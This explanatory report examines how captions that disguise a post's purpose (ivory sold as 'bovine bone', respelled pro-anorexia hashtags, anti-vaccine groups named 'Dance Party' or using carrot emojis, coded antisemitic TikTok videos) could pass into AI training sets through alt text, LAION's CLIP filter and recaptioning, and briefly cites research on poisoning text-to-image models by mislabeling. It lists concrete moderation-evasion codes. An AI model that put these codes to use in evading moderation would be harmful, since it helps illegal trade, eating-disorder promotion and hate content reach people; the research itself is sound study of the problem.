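# What AI models learn from online communities whose captions disguise their content

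## How captioned web images and text become training data

AI models that recognise images, draw them or write text learn largely from material that their developers collected on the public web, where pictures come with words written by other people. Some online communities choose those words to hide what a post is for. Insiders recognise the post, but moderators and outsiders overlook it, and a crawler copies the picture and the words together. What models learn from such posts remains an open question because no known study has isolated them in a training set and measured their effect. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related cases, though how words and pictures reach a model is better documented.

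eBay has long banned elephant ivory, for example, but sellers get round the ban by describing it as something else, most often "bovine bone". For *Elephant tusk ivory sold on eBay a decade after self-imposed ban*, BBC reporters bought three such objects on eBay UK and had scientists at Oxford University test them. A small carved head and a £25 bracelet turned out to be elephant tusk. In 2018 Caroline Cox of the University of Portsmouth and her team followed 632 "bovine bone" sales on the site over three months, and judged more than 500 of the pieces to be ivory. eBay replied that items under code words very rarely sell because buyers cannot find them, but the completed sales that Cox's team counted suggest that buyers do find them.

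Suppose a developer collects the photograph of the carved head along with the words "bovine bone" and trains a model on the two together. Does the model learn that tusk is bone? One listing among billions would hardly matter, but hundreds of listings that put the same wrong phrase on the same creamy material might. The answer depends first on which of the seller's words travel with the photograph, and then on what the developer does to the pair before training. (The BBC investigated a trade, not a dataset, and nobody has shown that these listings entered a training set. The carved head is an illustration and no more.)

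### Alt text and the people who write it

The text that dataset builders most often take with a web image is its alt text, which web pages include for screen readers and for cases where the image does not load. It sits in the page's code, and most visitors never see it. The *Images Tutorial* from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, recommends choosing alt text by what the image does on the page. A printer icon that works as a button needs alt text about printing, not about the drawing of a printer, and a purely decorative picture needs empty alt text. The exact look of a bird may matter much more on a site about birds than on a site about parks. Even conscientious alt text therefore describes only the parts of a picture that suit the page's purpose.

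Search engines gave site owners a second reason to write alt text. Google tells them it is the most important attribute for providing information about an image, and warns them against "keyword stuffing". For a photograph of a puppy, it recommends "Dalmatian puppy playing fetch" rather than a list of breeds that ends with "puppy food".

Commercial writing of this sort makes up a visible part of what models learn from. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp traced the origins of LAION-5B, a public training set of 5.85 billion images, each paired with the alt text found beside it. About one pair in forty came from Pinterest, which turns alt text into the visible captions on its pages, so users learned to write it before posting. Another 140 million pairs came from Shopify, which hosts online shops whose owners often write alt text with search rankings in mind. SlidePlayer, a presentation-sharing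 site, seems to fill the field automatically with the words on the slide. Buschek and Thorp conclude that alt text most often describes what site owners want algorithms to see. They give no count to support "most often", but these three sites alone account for about 367 million pairs.

When nobody writes alt text for an image, a platform may generate it. Facebook has done so since 2016, at first with a model that recognised 100 concepts and had learned them from pictures labelled by hand. According to Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021), the next version recognised more than 1,200 concepts and was built on a model trained on billions of public Instagram images, with users' hashtags as labels. One user's hashtag could thus indirectly influence the alt text for a stranger's photograph. Facebook kept only the concepts that its models identified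 with high precision, which reduces this influence but does not eliminate it.

Many web images have missing or useless alt text. HTTP Archive (2025), a project that records how websites are built, found no alt attribute on 13 to 14% of images and an empty one on 30%. About 8.5% of alt texts ended in a file extension such as .jpg, usually because software had pasted in the filename. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, judged that nearly a third of images on the home pages of the million most popular sites had missing, questionable or repetitive alt text. Dataset builders can skip images that have no text, but text such as "image" or a filename causes more trouble and is the main reason for the filters described below.

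### Captions and hashtags

In *Concadia*, Kreiss, Fang and colleagues (2021) distinguish alt text, which stands in for an image the reader cannot see, from a caption, which adds something for a reader who is looking at the image. Their example is a picture in Wikipedia's article on bananas. The alt text describes the picture as a grocery store photo of several bunches of bananas, while the caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main commercial variety. By this distinction, the text of a social-media post is a caption. A hashtag is neither, since people use it mainly to group posts and make them findable.

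Captions are also more common than alt text. In a 2020 sample of English Wikipedia, Kreiss and colleagues estimated that about 91% of images had a caption and 6% had alt text. They compared the two texts for 96,918 images that had both and found that their content overlapped more than it would by chance, but that captions contained more proper names and alt text contained more adjectives and common nouns.

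The difference matters for disguised text because a caption can omit the most important thing in a picture without looking odd, since readers expect it to leave out what they can see, whereas alt text that did so would fail at its job. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) observes that the text-to-image literature mostly ignores this distinction and uses "captioning" for systems that write descriptions. Kreiss and colleagues class datasets built from alt text as collections of descriptions because alt text is chiefly meant to replace the image. The shops and slide decks in LAION-5B suggest that alt text serves this purpose less consistently in practice than the standard intends.

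### From crawl to dataset

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, the model that set off much of this work. LAION, a German non-profit, built two open substitutes, LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B in 2022. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes step by step how LAION built the second dataset, which makes it the best historical example to follow.

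The LAION team started with Common Crawl, an organisation that has copied public web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. At the time, each snapshot held around three billion pages. The team searched the snapshots for image tags, kept the images that had alt text, and discarded the rest of each page. For the carved head, that would be a considerable loss. Cox's team relied partly on other details in the listings, because sellers of ivory tend to give an item's exact weight, which determines its value. If the alt text reads "carved bovine bone head", the training pair names the wrong material and omits the weight. The photograph may still show Schreger lines, the growth lines that identify carved ivory, but the CLIP model that LAION used shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, and fine lines may well disappear at that size.

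A program then guessed the language of each text. It often failed on short texts, such as product names, and these went into a part of the dataset for texts with no clear language. After downloading the images, the team applied some crude rules. It dropped images that were redundant, very large or potentially malicious. It also dropped pairs with less than five kilobytes of image data or fewer than five characters of text, so a caption such as "bovine bone" would be long enough to pass.

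Then came the similarity filter, a rule that keeps a pair only if a CLIP model scores image and text as similar enough. CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. During training the networks receive a batch of *N* pairs and compute a similarity *s*(*i*, *j*) between every image *i* and every text *j*. For each image, training then raises the quantity

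exp(*s*(*i*, *i*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)/τ)

which is the weight of the image's own text as a share of the weight of all the texts in the batch. The number τ, which the model adjusts as it learns, controls how sharply the formula separates a good match from a nearly good one. Training does the same in the other direction for each text. Over hundreds of millions of pairs, this pulls the numbers for a picture towards those for the words that came with it, and away from those for words that came with other pictures. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. If "bovine bone" accompanies pictures of tusk often enough, a model lowers its error by placing the two close together.

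This similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as directions in space. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION kept pairs that scored at least 0.3 for LAION-400M and used a lower threshold for the larger set.

| Dataset | Image-text pairs | Lowest similarity kept |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 0.3 |
| LAION-5B, English | 2.32 billion | 0.28 |
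| LAION-5B, other languages | 2.26 billion | 0.26 |
| LAION-5B, no clear language | 1.27 billion | 0.26 |

For LAION-5B, the filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of the remaining pairs score within 0.01 of the cut-off, so raising it by 0.01 would have removed more than 937 million of them. Hardly any pair scores above 0.5, and the highest scores tend to go to images containing printed words that match the alt text. A photograph of a carving with "bovine bone" written across it and in its alt text would therefore probably score well, whatever the carving was made of. The filter measures how well picture and words agree, as judged by a model that itself learned from web captions, and how well it catches disguised captions is a separate question.

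In the last step before release, Schuhmann and colleagues tagged potentially offensive images instead of deleting them, because they thought researchers should decide for themselves what to include. An NSFW classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe, and flagged about 3% of them. A second classifier looked for other inappropriate content, such as depictions of harm. The team did try to filter out illegal material, but auditors later found some in the set. None of these tools would have flagged an image of a carved head.

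### What models do with the words

A CLIP model trained on such pairs can sort pictures into categories without labelled examples of them. The user describes each category in a short text, and the model picks the text closest to the image. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, OpenAI's version reached 76.2% accuracy this way, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier attempt. Even careless web text therefore teaches a model a great deal about what things look like. A model that had learned the ivory sellers' usage would apply it in the same way, and might label a tusk "bovine bone".

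Text-to-image models learn from the same pairs in a different way. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained it on subsets of LAION-5B. In training, the computer adds random noise to an image, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy image and its text. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, using the user's prompt as the text. Words that accompanied a certain look in training steer the picture towards that look. A user who asked for a bovine bone carving might get something with the colour and polish of ivory, and would have no way to tell why.

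Developers usually train language models on the text of web pages, without the pictures. The model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from those before it. Captions, hashtags and listing titles are part of this text, and alt text may be too, depending on the extraction software. This process drops the photograph and keeps the words around the false term, whereas LAION does the reverse. A model trained on whole listings can learn that "bovine bone" tends to appear beside exact weights and, in some cases, prices in the thousands of pounds. Its training data may also include the BBC article, which explains the code.

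### Recaptioning

Since 2023, many developers of text-to-image models have replaced the original captions of their training images with new ones written by a vision-language model, which takes in an image and writes text about it. This is called recaptioning. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the documentation of 13 popular text-to-image models. Three gave no concrete information about their training data. Of the other ten, nine used images from the internet. OpenAI's report on DALL-E 3 was the first to state that captions from a vision-language model improved results significantly, and every documented model after it in the survey uses them. OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models, while the other developers used publicly available ones.

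The newest model in that survey dates from October 2024, so the survey doesn't show what the leading developers do in 2026. Alt text is still in use. CommonPool, a later collection of 12.8 billion pairs, also draws on Common Crawl and includes CLIP scores. Alt text is also changing, because many web platforms now offer to write it with AI, according to HTTP Archive.

Recaptioning would replace the seller's "bovine bone" with the captioning model's description of the photograph, perhaps "a small carved head in a pale material". Wu and colleagues point out that this normally removes wrong captions. But developers also train vision-language models on image-text pairs, so a captioning model that had learned from enough listings like this one might label the tusk "bone" even without the seller's caption.

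## What makes a text a disguise, and how it differs from noise, slang and euphemism

An ivory seller's caption "bovine bone" is a disguise because it meets three conditions. It misleads outsiders, who take the carving for cattle bone. Insiders, in this case buyers who know the code, can tell that the post is selling ivory. Finally, whoever chose the words meant them to mislead. A text that meets only one or two of these conditions may look much the same in a dataset, but it arises differently and needs a different name.

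The conditions adapt an idea from the study of conversation. Clark (1996), in *Using language*, distinguishes the participants in a conversation from its overhearers. Speakers are responsible for making sense to the participants but not to the overhearers. Overhearers who are openly present are bystanders, and those who listen without the speaker's knowledge are eavesdroppers. On the web, moderators are bystanders, since people who post generally know about them. A crawler that copies pages for a training set is more like an eavesdropper. The ivory seller wrote "bovine bone" with eBay in mind and probably never thought of dataset builders, but the words mislead them too.

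Clark and his colleague Edward Schaefer also identified four ways a speaker can deal with overhearers, which Shardimgaliev (2017) sets out in *Disguised Legislation?*, a philosophy thesis on laws that carry different messages for different readers. The speaker can ignore overhearers, let them understand, conceal the meaning from them or disguise it. Concealment leaves overhearers aware that they have missed something, whereas disguise leaves them believing that they have understood. Suppose two people both know that "the bank" means a financial institution, and one proposes meeting there within earshot of a third person, who thinks of the riverbank. The disguise works only if the third person lacks knowledge that the other two share and doesn't realise it.

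Clark and Schaefer concluded that these requirements make disguise difficult and very rare. They were considering conversation, where a speaker must improvise for whoever is listening. An online community can agree on a phrase once and reuse it in thousands of posts, so the conclusion may not apply to captions.

### False descriptions and concealed purposes

Disguised text comes in two forms. A false description misstates what the image shows, such as "bovine bone" under a picture of tusk. A caption with a concealed purpose describes the image accurately but hides what the post is for. If the seller had instead written "small carved head, 43 grams", every word would be true, but an experienced buyer might still infer from the exact weight that the piece was ivory. An outsider would notice only an ornament with an unusually careful description.

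A similarity filter can only detect a mismatch between a picture and its caption, so what it catches depends on the form of the disguise. A false description contains a mismatch in principle, though the filter may miss it. A photograph of a whole tusk labelled "wooden spoon" would probably score badly, but a polished ivory carving labelled "bovine bone" might score well because ivory and bone look so alike. If the caption describes the picture truthfully and hides only the purpose of posting it, there is no mismatch to detect, and the more accurate the caption is, the more likely it is to pass. To find the purpose, someone has to look at the comments, the account's other posts or the people who gather there.

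A model could learn the wrong name for something from captions that describe it falsely. If the captions are accurate but conceal a purpose, the model could instead learn that certain words tend to accompany a certain kind of content. That association would be statistically correct, but it might surprise a user who typed those words innocently.

Insiders and outsiders read the same words differently, so calling a caption false requires a standard. Shardimgaliev follows Clark in arguing that only the addressees' reading can settle what a speaker means, since overhearers are guessing. By that rule, "bovine bone" means ivory when a seller addresses buyers who know the code, and the caption is true. Michaelson, in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, Sneaky Reference*, objects to a related and widely held view that a word refers to whatever the speaker intends the audience to pick out. If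 that were right, nobody could knowingly use a word while expecting the audience to misunderstand it, and people plainly do. For training data, a description should count as false if it is false on the ordinary meaning of its words, however insiders read it, because most other captions use the words that way and so do the people who later type prompts.

Nobody can identify a disguise from the wording alone, because the same words may correctly describe another item. Cox's team judged most, but not all, of the "bovine bone" items sold on eBay to be ivory, so some sellers may have been honest.

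### Algospeak and the catalogues of indirect wording

The best-known relative of disguised text is algospeak. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) define it as a register, or style of communication, in which people deliberately alter the form of what they express, such as its spelling, vocabulary, sound, grammar or symbols, so that addressees can still recover the meaning but fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it. The definition borrows Clark's addressees and bystanders but treats software as the bystander. Fillies and colleagues call this an inversion of classical cryptography, which tries to keep human eavesdroppers out while machines process the message.

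Algospeak is meant to get past automated filters, while disguised text is meant to mislead people. The spelling "coc@!ne" may get past a word filter, but any human moderator can read it, so it is algospeak and not a disguise. When people replace a sensitive word with an ordinary one that has a private meaning, the result can be both.

Fillies and colleagues classify language by how heavily the writer has altered the wording and by how many people in the conversation understand it. Algospeak is heavily altered but widely understood. If the writer alters it further, it becomes coded language, which most people can't follow. The point where this happens, which they call "majority understandable modulation", depends on how much background the people share. A caption can thus be coded language to the general public but clear to a forum's regulars, and disguised text relies on this difference.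 The classification doesn't separate readers who are baffled from readers who confidently pick the wrong meaning, although the text is a disguise only for the second group.

Other researchers have catalogued the techniques. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, sort indirect wording into 11 classes and 33 narrower mechanisms, according to how a human reader gets from the surface to the hidden meaning. Six of the classes change the form of the expression:

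- respelling
- substituting similar sounds
- abbreviating
- applying a reversible code
- building a new word out of recognisable parts
- moving into another language or script

Four more classes use ordinary words indirectly: existing expressions that a community has given a new meaning, nicknames for people or companies, roundabout descriptions, and metaphors or words for something closely connected with the subject. The last class covers emoji and other symbols. An expression can belong to several classes, and "bovine bone" fits best among existing expressions with a new meaning.

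Earlier catalogues were narrower. One, for example, covered the ways Chinese internet users disguise names, and another covered self-censorship on TikTok. Breadth seems to help. Adding Firoozfar and colleagues' taxonomy to GPT-5.4's instructions raised its accuracy at spotting posts with indirect wording from 78.5% to 84.3%, while the two narrower catalogues lowered it slightly.

The taxonomy excludes, by design, why people hide a meaning and what that meaning is about. This is reasonable for detection, since annotators can agree on wording more easily than on motives. Two annotators who labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky reached a kappa of 0.85 on whether a post contained indirect wording, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But every class requires an expression with a hidden meaning, and a caption can conceal its purpose without one, as in "small carved head, 43 grams",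 where each word has its usual meaning.

### Texts that resemble a disguise

Several other kinds of text share some of these features.

| Kind of text | Does it mislead outsiders? | Can insiders recover a hidden purpose? | Does the writer mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless alt text | Sometimes | No | No |
| Comment on an image | Rarely | There is none | No |
| Jargon | No, it puzzles them | There is none | No |
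| Polite euphemism | No | There is none | No |
| Encryption | No, it openly shuts them out | Yes, with the key | No |
| Clickbait | Yes | There are no insiders | Yes |
| Political dog whistle | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |

Careless alt text and comments are the most likely to be confused with disguises in a dataset, because they too match their images poorly. A shop that copies the alt text of a blue jacket onto a red one has published a false statement, but it isn't hiding a meaning that only insiders know. Comments can match poorly without being false. In *C-CLIP*, Theisen and Scheirer distinguish descriptive text, which states what is in an image, from commentative text, which offers an opinion or explanation. For a photograph of an elephant, "an elephant standing next to a tree in a field" is descriptive, while a headline about Kenya's anti-poaching efforts is commentative and names nothing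 visible in the photograph.

Theisen and Scheirer tested how well CLIP models match images with descriptive and commentative text, using tweets about protests in Brazil and Telegram posts about the war in Ukraine as the commentative examples. Models that reach up to 99% accuracy on descriptive text did 60% worse on average on the posts. Theisen and Scheirer attribute the drop to training on purely descriptive text, though web alt text is often less descriptive than that. They also say that most text on social media is commentative. If so, a filter that treated every low similarity score as a sign of disguise would mostly flag people commenting on their pictures.

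Jargon and encryption hide things without deceiving anyone. A patient notices when two doctors use unfamiliar medical terms, and someone who finds an encrypted message knows it has content they can't read. In Clark and Schaefer's terms, encryption is concealment, and jargon is usually indifference to whoever overhears. Polite euphemism hides nothing, since everyone knows what "passed away" means. Clickbait is meant to deceive, but it deceives its whole audience, and no group of regulars can tell from the headline what the article is really for.

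Dog whistles come much closer. In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) takes up the linguist Kimberly Witten's definition of a dog whistle as a speech act designed to have two plausible interpretations, one of them a coded message for part of the audience that the rest don't know exists. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary political rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians recognised a favourite phrase about the power of Christ.

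This example is deliberate, misleads outsiders and reaches insiders, but unlike disguised text, it is also meant for outsiders. Bush wanted votes from both groups and had a message for each. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* accordingly includes a primary meaning for the audience at large in its definition. The ivory seller has no message for moderators and would prefer that they never looked. A dog whistle also carries its own message, whereas a disguised caption hides what the attached material is for. The boundary isn't sharp, and a caption could be both. There are so many similar forms that Witten (2023), in *The Definition and Typological Model of a Dogwhistle*, uses an 11-part model to tell dog whistles from puns, innuendo and inside jokes.

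Saul adds a covert kind of dog whistle, which works only as long as its audience fails to notice it. In one experiment, researchers asked people whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on programmes against poverty. The answers had no relationship with the respondents' racial attitudes, but when the question said "violent inner city criminals", those attitudes strongly influenced the answers. Covert dog whistles aren't disguises, because no insider decodes them.

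They do suggest a parallel with training data, though. In another experiment that Saul describes, an advertisement about government spending strengthened the link between viewers' racial resentment and their choice of candidate, even when its pictures had nothing to do with race. Saul traces this to a long Republican effort to associate government spending with racial minorities. During that effort, news coverage of government assistance came to focus disproportionately on Black recipients. Years of pairing a neutral phrase with one kind of picture had apparently changed what people thought of when they heard the phrase. This evidence is about people, so it applies to models only by analogy.

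### Intention and deniability

People can also repeat a dog whistle without recognizing it. During the 1988 US presidential campaign, supporters of George H. W. Bush attacked his opponent with an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on temporary release. The advertisement never mentioned race. It ran only briefly in a small area, but television news replayed it repeatedly in reports about crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles" and doesn't hold the reporters responsible for the original.

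Disguised captions can spread in the same way. A dealer who buys a carving labeled "bovine bone", and believes the label, may copy the phrase into a new listing. The copy misleads outsiders as much as the original did, and a model trained on both cannot tell them apart. The requirement that someone meant to mislead therefore applies only to the people who introduced the phrase as a cover.

Intention belongs in the definition of a disguise, even though it isn't visible in an image-text pair, because it predicts how the wording will behave. People who want to mislead moderators and still reach their customers have to converge on phrases the customers know, and they have a reason to change those phrases once moderators recognize them. Careless mistakes show neither pattern. A dataset builder who knows that a community is hiding something can therefore expect it to repeat certain phrases and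 then suddenly replace them.

Deniability is a poorer test, because a caption that everyone sees through is still deniable but no longer a disguise. Saul reports the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's account of insinuation, in which a speaker communicates something off the record and is unwilling to own up to it. "Bovine bone" gives an ivory seller this kind of cover, because the seller can always claim an honest mistake. But plenty of deniable speech fools nobody. In MIT's *Why bother with plausible deniability?*, the philosopher Sam Berstler suggests that deniability can be a by-product of other social practices, such as open secrecy, in which people avoid acknowledging what they all know.

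### Hard cases

Some popular "life hack" accounts on TikTok show people plunging their bare feet into silicone or smearing food over their toes, supposedly to treat dry skin. Many viewers suspect the videos cater to people with sexual fetishes. Alix Fox, a writer and broadcaster, watched a selection for the BBC's *TikTok life hacks* and recognised several themes she associates with fetishes. She thought the companies behind the videos must know which types attract the most views. One of the biggest accounts had 11 million followers. An adult website had named a section after one of the major crafting pages, so at least part of the audience does find a sexual purpose in these videos.

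The makers may not have put it there on purpose. TikTok bans content that depicts a sexual fetish, but it reviewed the clips and found that they broke no rule. Fox herself called intent "extremely difficult to prove" and acknowledged that some people may watch the videos to relax. She also pointed out that the algorithm rewards any reaction, positive or negative, sexual or innocent. A serious alternative explanation is therefore that a company kept copying its most-watched videos and drifted towards this material without anyone planning to hide anything. The label also doesn't fool everyone, since many viewers say in the comments what they think is going on.

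On this evidence, the life hacks seem to have a concealed purpose but don't meet the definition. They would meet it if there were proof that the makers chose the "life hack" label to get fetish material past moderators. That proof would have to come from the makers' own messages or accounts, because the captions would read the same either way.

Sometimes the maker is sincere and only the audience has another purpose. Vice's *'Fetish Miners' Are Targeting Underage YouTube Creators* quotes the YouTuber Rebecca Flint, who defines fetish mining as "soliciting fetish content from somebody without them knowing the true purpose". Most reports of it come from adult women who make ASMR videos, which use soft sounds to relax the listener. One of them, Lilliana De, says some viewers ask her to tap on something black while wearing red nail polish.

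If she makes the video and titles it "tapping sounds", the title is an honest description, whatever some viewers do with the video. The request is a disguise because it hides its purpose from her, the writer means it to, and others with the same interest could recognise it. She is the outsider in this exchange. Strangers who collect sincere videos can also create a disguise later, for instance by reposting one under a title that only their circle understands. The same video might then enter a training set twice, once with an honest text and once with a disguised one, so the definition has to apply to the pairing of a text with an image, not to the image alone.

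Support groups may hide their words for good reasons. Palombo (2024), in *"Sexual Context Collapse" on TikTok*, describes how Tumblr's 2018 ban on adult content also removed art and LGBTQ stories and stifled discussions of sexual health, because the automated filters couldn't tell them from pornography. People who have lost posts this way have a motive to change their wording. If they respell a sensitive word so that software misses it but any human can still read it, they are using algospeak and not deceiving any person.

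Suppose a group for people recovering from an eating disorder calls itself a gardening club and labels its posts to match, so that moderators will think it is one. Members know what the posts are for and outsiders don't, as the group intended. This is disguised text, just as "bovine bone" is. The definition doesn't depend on harm, so a developer who removed all disguised text from a training set would remove this group's posts along with the ivory posts.

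## How communities disguise their posts and what moderation does to the disguise

The recovery group that calls itself a gardening club is invented, but researchers have documented real communities that do something similar. The best-studied are people who promote eating disorders, opponents of vaccination, ivory sellers and far-right TikTok users. The evidence comes from the platforms where they post, so it directly shows how people hide a post's purpose and react to moderators, but we can only infer what it means for training data.

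### Respelled hashtags on Instagram

In April 2012 Instagram banned several hashtags that promoted eating disorders, including #thinspo (short for "thinspiration"), which people attach to pictures of very thin bodies. Members of the community then began to respell the hashtags. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at Georgia Tech published a study of the respellings in 2016, and *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) used the same posts to trace how the spellings changed.

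Instagram had blocked searches for many of the banned tags, so Chancellor's team started from nine related tags that still worked. They collected posts under these for 30 days, listed the most popular hashtags, and discarded ambiguous ones, such as #fat, and any about recovery. They used the remaining 72 to collect 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014. Instagram had banned 17 of the most popular tags or placed them behind a warning, and the team matched 672 respellings to these 17 by hand. About 2.4 million posts had at least one of the 689 tags, and 51% of those posts had only respellings.

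Stewart and colleagues measured how far a respelling had drifted from the original by counting the letters inserted, deleted or replaced. #anarexia is one change away from #anorexia, and #anoreksya is three. Respellings one change away became slightly less likely to appear in a post over time. For those four changes away, the odds of appearing rose by around 4% a week, which would compound to a six- to eightfold increase in a year.

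Twitter had not restricted these hashtags, so it shows roughly what would have happened on Instagram without a ban. In a sample of 4,043 tweets with the same tags, 15% contained a respelling, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. Only 23 of the tweets had a respelling more than one step away from the original spelling. The share on Instagram rose by 13 percentage points after the ban, while Twitter's did not change significantly. The two platforms had somewhat different users, but a general fashion for odd spellings would probably have reached both, so the ban is the most likely cause of the rise on Instagram.

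The 51.9% figure overstates how much evasion there was. The most common "respellings" one step away included #bulimic and #eatingdisorders, which are ordinary word forms. Many of those the most steps away were #secretsociety with digits or an underscore added, and adding "123" counts as three steps although it hides nothing more. The words "secret society" reveal that there is a secret but give an outsider no hint that it concerns eating disorders, unlike algospeak such as #anarexia, which anyone can read.

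Newcomers, who had posted under these tags for less than ten weeks, used the most distorted spellings. As they stayed, they drifted back towards the standard ones, while later arrivals distorted the spellings further. Stewart and colleagues suggest that new members may want to prove that they belong or to claim a tag of their own. Many "newcomers" may instead have been old members who had opened new accounts after a ban and were trying to avoid a second one. It isn't possible to tell from the posts alone which explanation is right.

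### Eating-disorder videos without the words

Short videos let people put much less of their message in text. Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues (2026), in *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, illustrate this with a video of an empty bowl. The song mentions wanting a "perfect body", the on-screen text reads "breakfast", and the only hashtag is one that most people use for 3D modelling. Each part is harmless by itself, but someone who knows the community can work out what they mean together.

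Another of their examples is a picture of a girl sitting with a fawn, posted with the words "accountability thread". Deer stand for frailty in this community, and members understand "accountability" as a request to report their height and weight in the comments. If the picture were captioned "girl with a fawn" instead, the caption would be accurate, and only the replies would reveal the post's purpose. A training pair includes the picture and caption but leaves out the replies.

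Shaveet and colleagues chose these examples to argue for a new kind of dataset, so the examples don't show how common such posts are. They want clinicians to label videos alongside people who already come across the material, often while recovering from an eating disorder, because clinicians alone would miss the signals. Their first dataset of this kind covers one year of TikTok.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues, 2024) found that coded eating-disorder hashtags on TikTok appear together with mainstream ones, so someone who searches for an ordinary term may come across the disguised posts. Mainstream hashtags were generally associated with positive reactions, while the coded ones were associated with a wider range of emotions, including stronger negative ones.

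### Vaccine groups under other names

For *Vaccine information seeking and sharing*, Koltai (2020) interviewed 15 members of anti-vaccine Facebook groups in late 2019 and collected about 600 posts from 20 groups. Facebook had changed its algorithms that year to limit the spread of such groups, and the members knew it. They wrote "va((ine", renamed their groups with phrases such as "health freedom", and posted screenshots instead of links. Some moved to other platforms.

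By July 2021, some anti-vaccine groups on Facebook had names unrelated to health. Gruber (2021), a technology blogger, quotes an NBC News report on groups called "Dance Party" or "Dinner Party", one of which had more than 40,000 followers. Members gave the reporters screenshots that included lists explaining the code. According to The Week's *How anti-vaccine groups are camouflaging themselves on Facebook*, "danced" and "drank beer" both meant getting vaccinated.

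PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, described an Instagram image with parts of the words "vaccinated" and "COVID" covered, apparently to defeat software that reads text in images. The Conversation's *How are social media platforms managing vaccine misinformation* reports that other people left the key words out altogether or wrote sarcastically to misdirect fact-checkers.

Hearing (2022) reported in Fortune that several Facebook groups were using a carrot emoji in place of the word "vaccine" that September. BBC's *Anti-vax groups use carrot emojis to hide Facebook posts* describes one with more than 250,000 members, whose rules said "Use code words for everything". Marc Owen Jones, a disinformation researcher who was invited to join, read accounts of relatives who had died shortly after "carrots" and was confused until he realised what the emoji was for. Meta, Facebook's parent company,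 removed the groups after the BBC told it about them, but they later reappeared in the BBC's searches.

These groups give the clearest evidence of intent of any of the cases, because members wrote down what they were doing. There is no comparable record from the makers of the TikTok life-hack videos. Some of the groups' codes were better disguises than others. An outsider would take "Dance Party" to mean a dance party, but a carrot in a story about a death mostly signals that something is missing.

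### Ivory on four eBay sites

Ivory sellers appear to have changed their words much less. The International Fund for Animal Welfare published a list of code words for ivory in 2014. In *Code word usage in the online ivory trade*, Alfino and Roberts (2018) searched eBay's British, French, Italian and Spanish sites for 19 of them in January and February 2017. They identified elephant ivory mainly by looking for Schreger lines in the sellers' photographs. To check the method, a second person classified 100 of the items. Agreement was good at first (a kappa of 0.67) and nearly perfect (0.98) after the pair fixed a problem with eBay's zoom feature.

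The searches returned 15,152 advertisements and 183 ivory items, offered by 113 sellers. Six of the code words accounted for nearly 80% of the finds, and mostly the same words were popular in all four countries. Alfino and Roberts replaced the words with letters in their results to avoid compromising enforcement.

So only about 1.2% of the advertisements using these code words could be identified as ivory. The true share is higher, since poor photographs hide the lines, but most people who used the words were probably describing something else. Cox's team, however, judged most "bovine bone" sales to be ivory. Code words evidently differ greatly in how reliably they indicate the hidden goods, so a model trained on the listings would learn some of them far more readily than others.

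A researcher can also start from the object, which avoids the need for a list of codes. Sofia Venturini and David Roberts did this with netsuke, small Japanese carvings often made of ivory, and looked at how sellers misdescribed the material. Miller reports in *Elephant ivory continues to be disguised and sold on eBay* that they too found elephant ivory on the site. The same approach could reveal false descriptions in a training set that nobody has yet recognised as codes, if the pictures are good enough.

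### A Nazi myth played for laughs

Agartha is a mythical utopia inside a hollow Earth. The modern version, shaped by esoteric authors after the Second World War, mixes "Aryan" supremacy with SS occultism and Nazi spaceships. *Hollow‑Earth myths and Nazi UFOs on TikTok*, by Risius and David, analyses a network of more than 43,000 TikTok videos related to Agartha and looks closely at some of them. In one, an AI-generated Hitler stands in Antarctica with an energy drink while Men at Work's "Down Under" plays. Others show elf-like people in an underground paradise. Hundreds of the videos include the number 271, a reference to the false claim that only 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust, and some flash a swastika for a fraction of a second.

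About 87% of the network's connections to other parts of TikTok ran through mainstream hashtags, such as the video game tag #roblox. Risius and David say that extremists may add these hashtags deliberately to get into everyday feeds. If so, #roblox on a video about an Aryan underworld is a false description. But people add popular hashtags to all sorts of videos to gain views, so the tag alone doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead.

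*Hate in Small Portions* (2026), a report on antisemitism on TikTok by Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz for VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism, found the same trend. Brodersen and Fielitz collected 20,965 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 through 34 hashtags and coded 2,446 of them by hand. About 3% of the coded posts were unambiguously antisemitic. Another 19% used allusions, numbers or plays on sound that allowed an antisemitic reading without stating it. These shares apply only to posts under the chosen hashtags, and Brodersen and Fielitz say they can't show how common antisemitism is on TikTok.

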